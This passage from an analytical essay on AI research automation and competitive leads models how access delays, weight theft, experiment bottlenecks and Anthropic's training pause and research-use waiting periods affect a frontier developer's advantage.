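If rf is below 1, the head start fades, and automation only slows the fading. The claim therefore depends on a self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate had not begun by September 2026. Even with f = 1.5, the lead grows when measured in efficiency but shrinks from about three months to five weeks when measured in time, because both developers are moving so fast. A five-week lead is durable only if the leader can use those weeks to do something the follower can't undo.

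A leader that also has more compute keeps its lead at any value of f. It would still keep a 9.5-month lead without automation, so the lead lasts because of the extra compute, and automation only makes it larger.

Amodei's argument also assumes that the leader's AI researchers work only for the leader. A company that sells access to its best model sells research labour to its competitors. If the follower in the worked example can rent the leader's newest model as cheaply as the leader runs it, both have equally good AI researchers. The feedback then drops out of the comparison, and with f = 1 the ratio of effective compute settles at 7.2 instead of 243. If the leader keeps each model to itself for a while, the result depends on how long:

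| Delay before the follower can use the leader's model | Long-run ratio of effective compute | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 3.4 months |
| 3 months | 22 | 5.3 months |
| 6 months | 66 | 7.3 months |
| 9.5 months or more | 243 | 9.5 months |

After 9.5 months, the follower's own models are as good as the ones it could rent, so a longer delay makes no difference. Holding models back for internal use is therefore worth far more to a leader once those models do research. Companies already hold models back for months at a time, as Anthropic has with three unreleased models. A leader can also sell a weaker version or limit how much any customer can run. It can forbid customers to use the model for AI research, but to enforce the ban it would have to recognise such work.

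A follower that steals a model's weights avoids all these limits. Suppose a leader builds a model, uses it to build a better one, and uses that to build a third. A follower that steals the third can start on the fourth without doing the research behind any of them. It still needs chips to run its new AI researchers, so the leader keeps its compute advantage but loses its accumulated advantage in AI researchers.

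The lead also stops compounding if experiments are the bottleneck. Under Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, smarter AI researchers on either side would mostly be waiting for chips to run experiments on, and the long-run ratio would be at most 7.2. A country or company that believed this would protect its lead in compute and worry less about automating research first.

Finally, the leader has to keep developing new models. Anthropic has postponed the pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" given how close the competition is. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to security and compliance work.

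In the worked example, a complete six-week halt would remove about a quarter of the leader's 5.3-month lead under free sharing. If both developers were progressing twice as fast, the lead would be 2.7 months and the halt would remove about half of it. Anthropic would probably lose less than this, because its researchers and their AI systems can keep looking for methods while the training run is paused.

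Anthropic also bars each new model that advances the frontier from research on later models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Such a wait would interrupt the feedback. Anthropic finished its three unreleased models one or two months apart, and at that pace a 90-day wait would leave each model out of date before it could start on research. If a law imposed the same wait on everyone, both developers would progress more slowly, but in the model without copying, the follower would still be 9.5 months behind. If the wait applied only to the leader, the follower would gain on it. Critics raised this problem as soon as the essay appeared, pointing out that Google showed no sign of slowing down.
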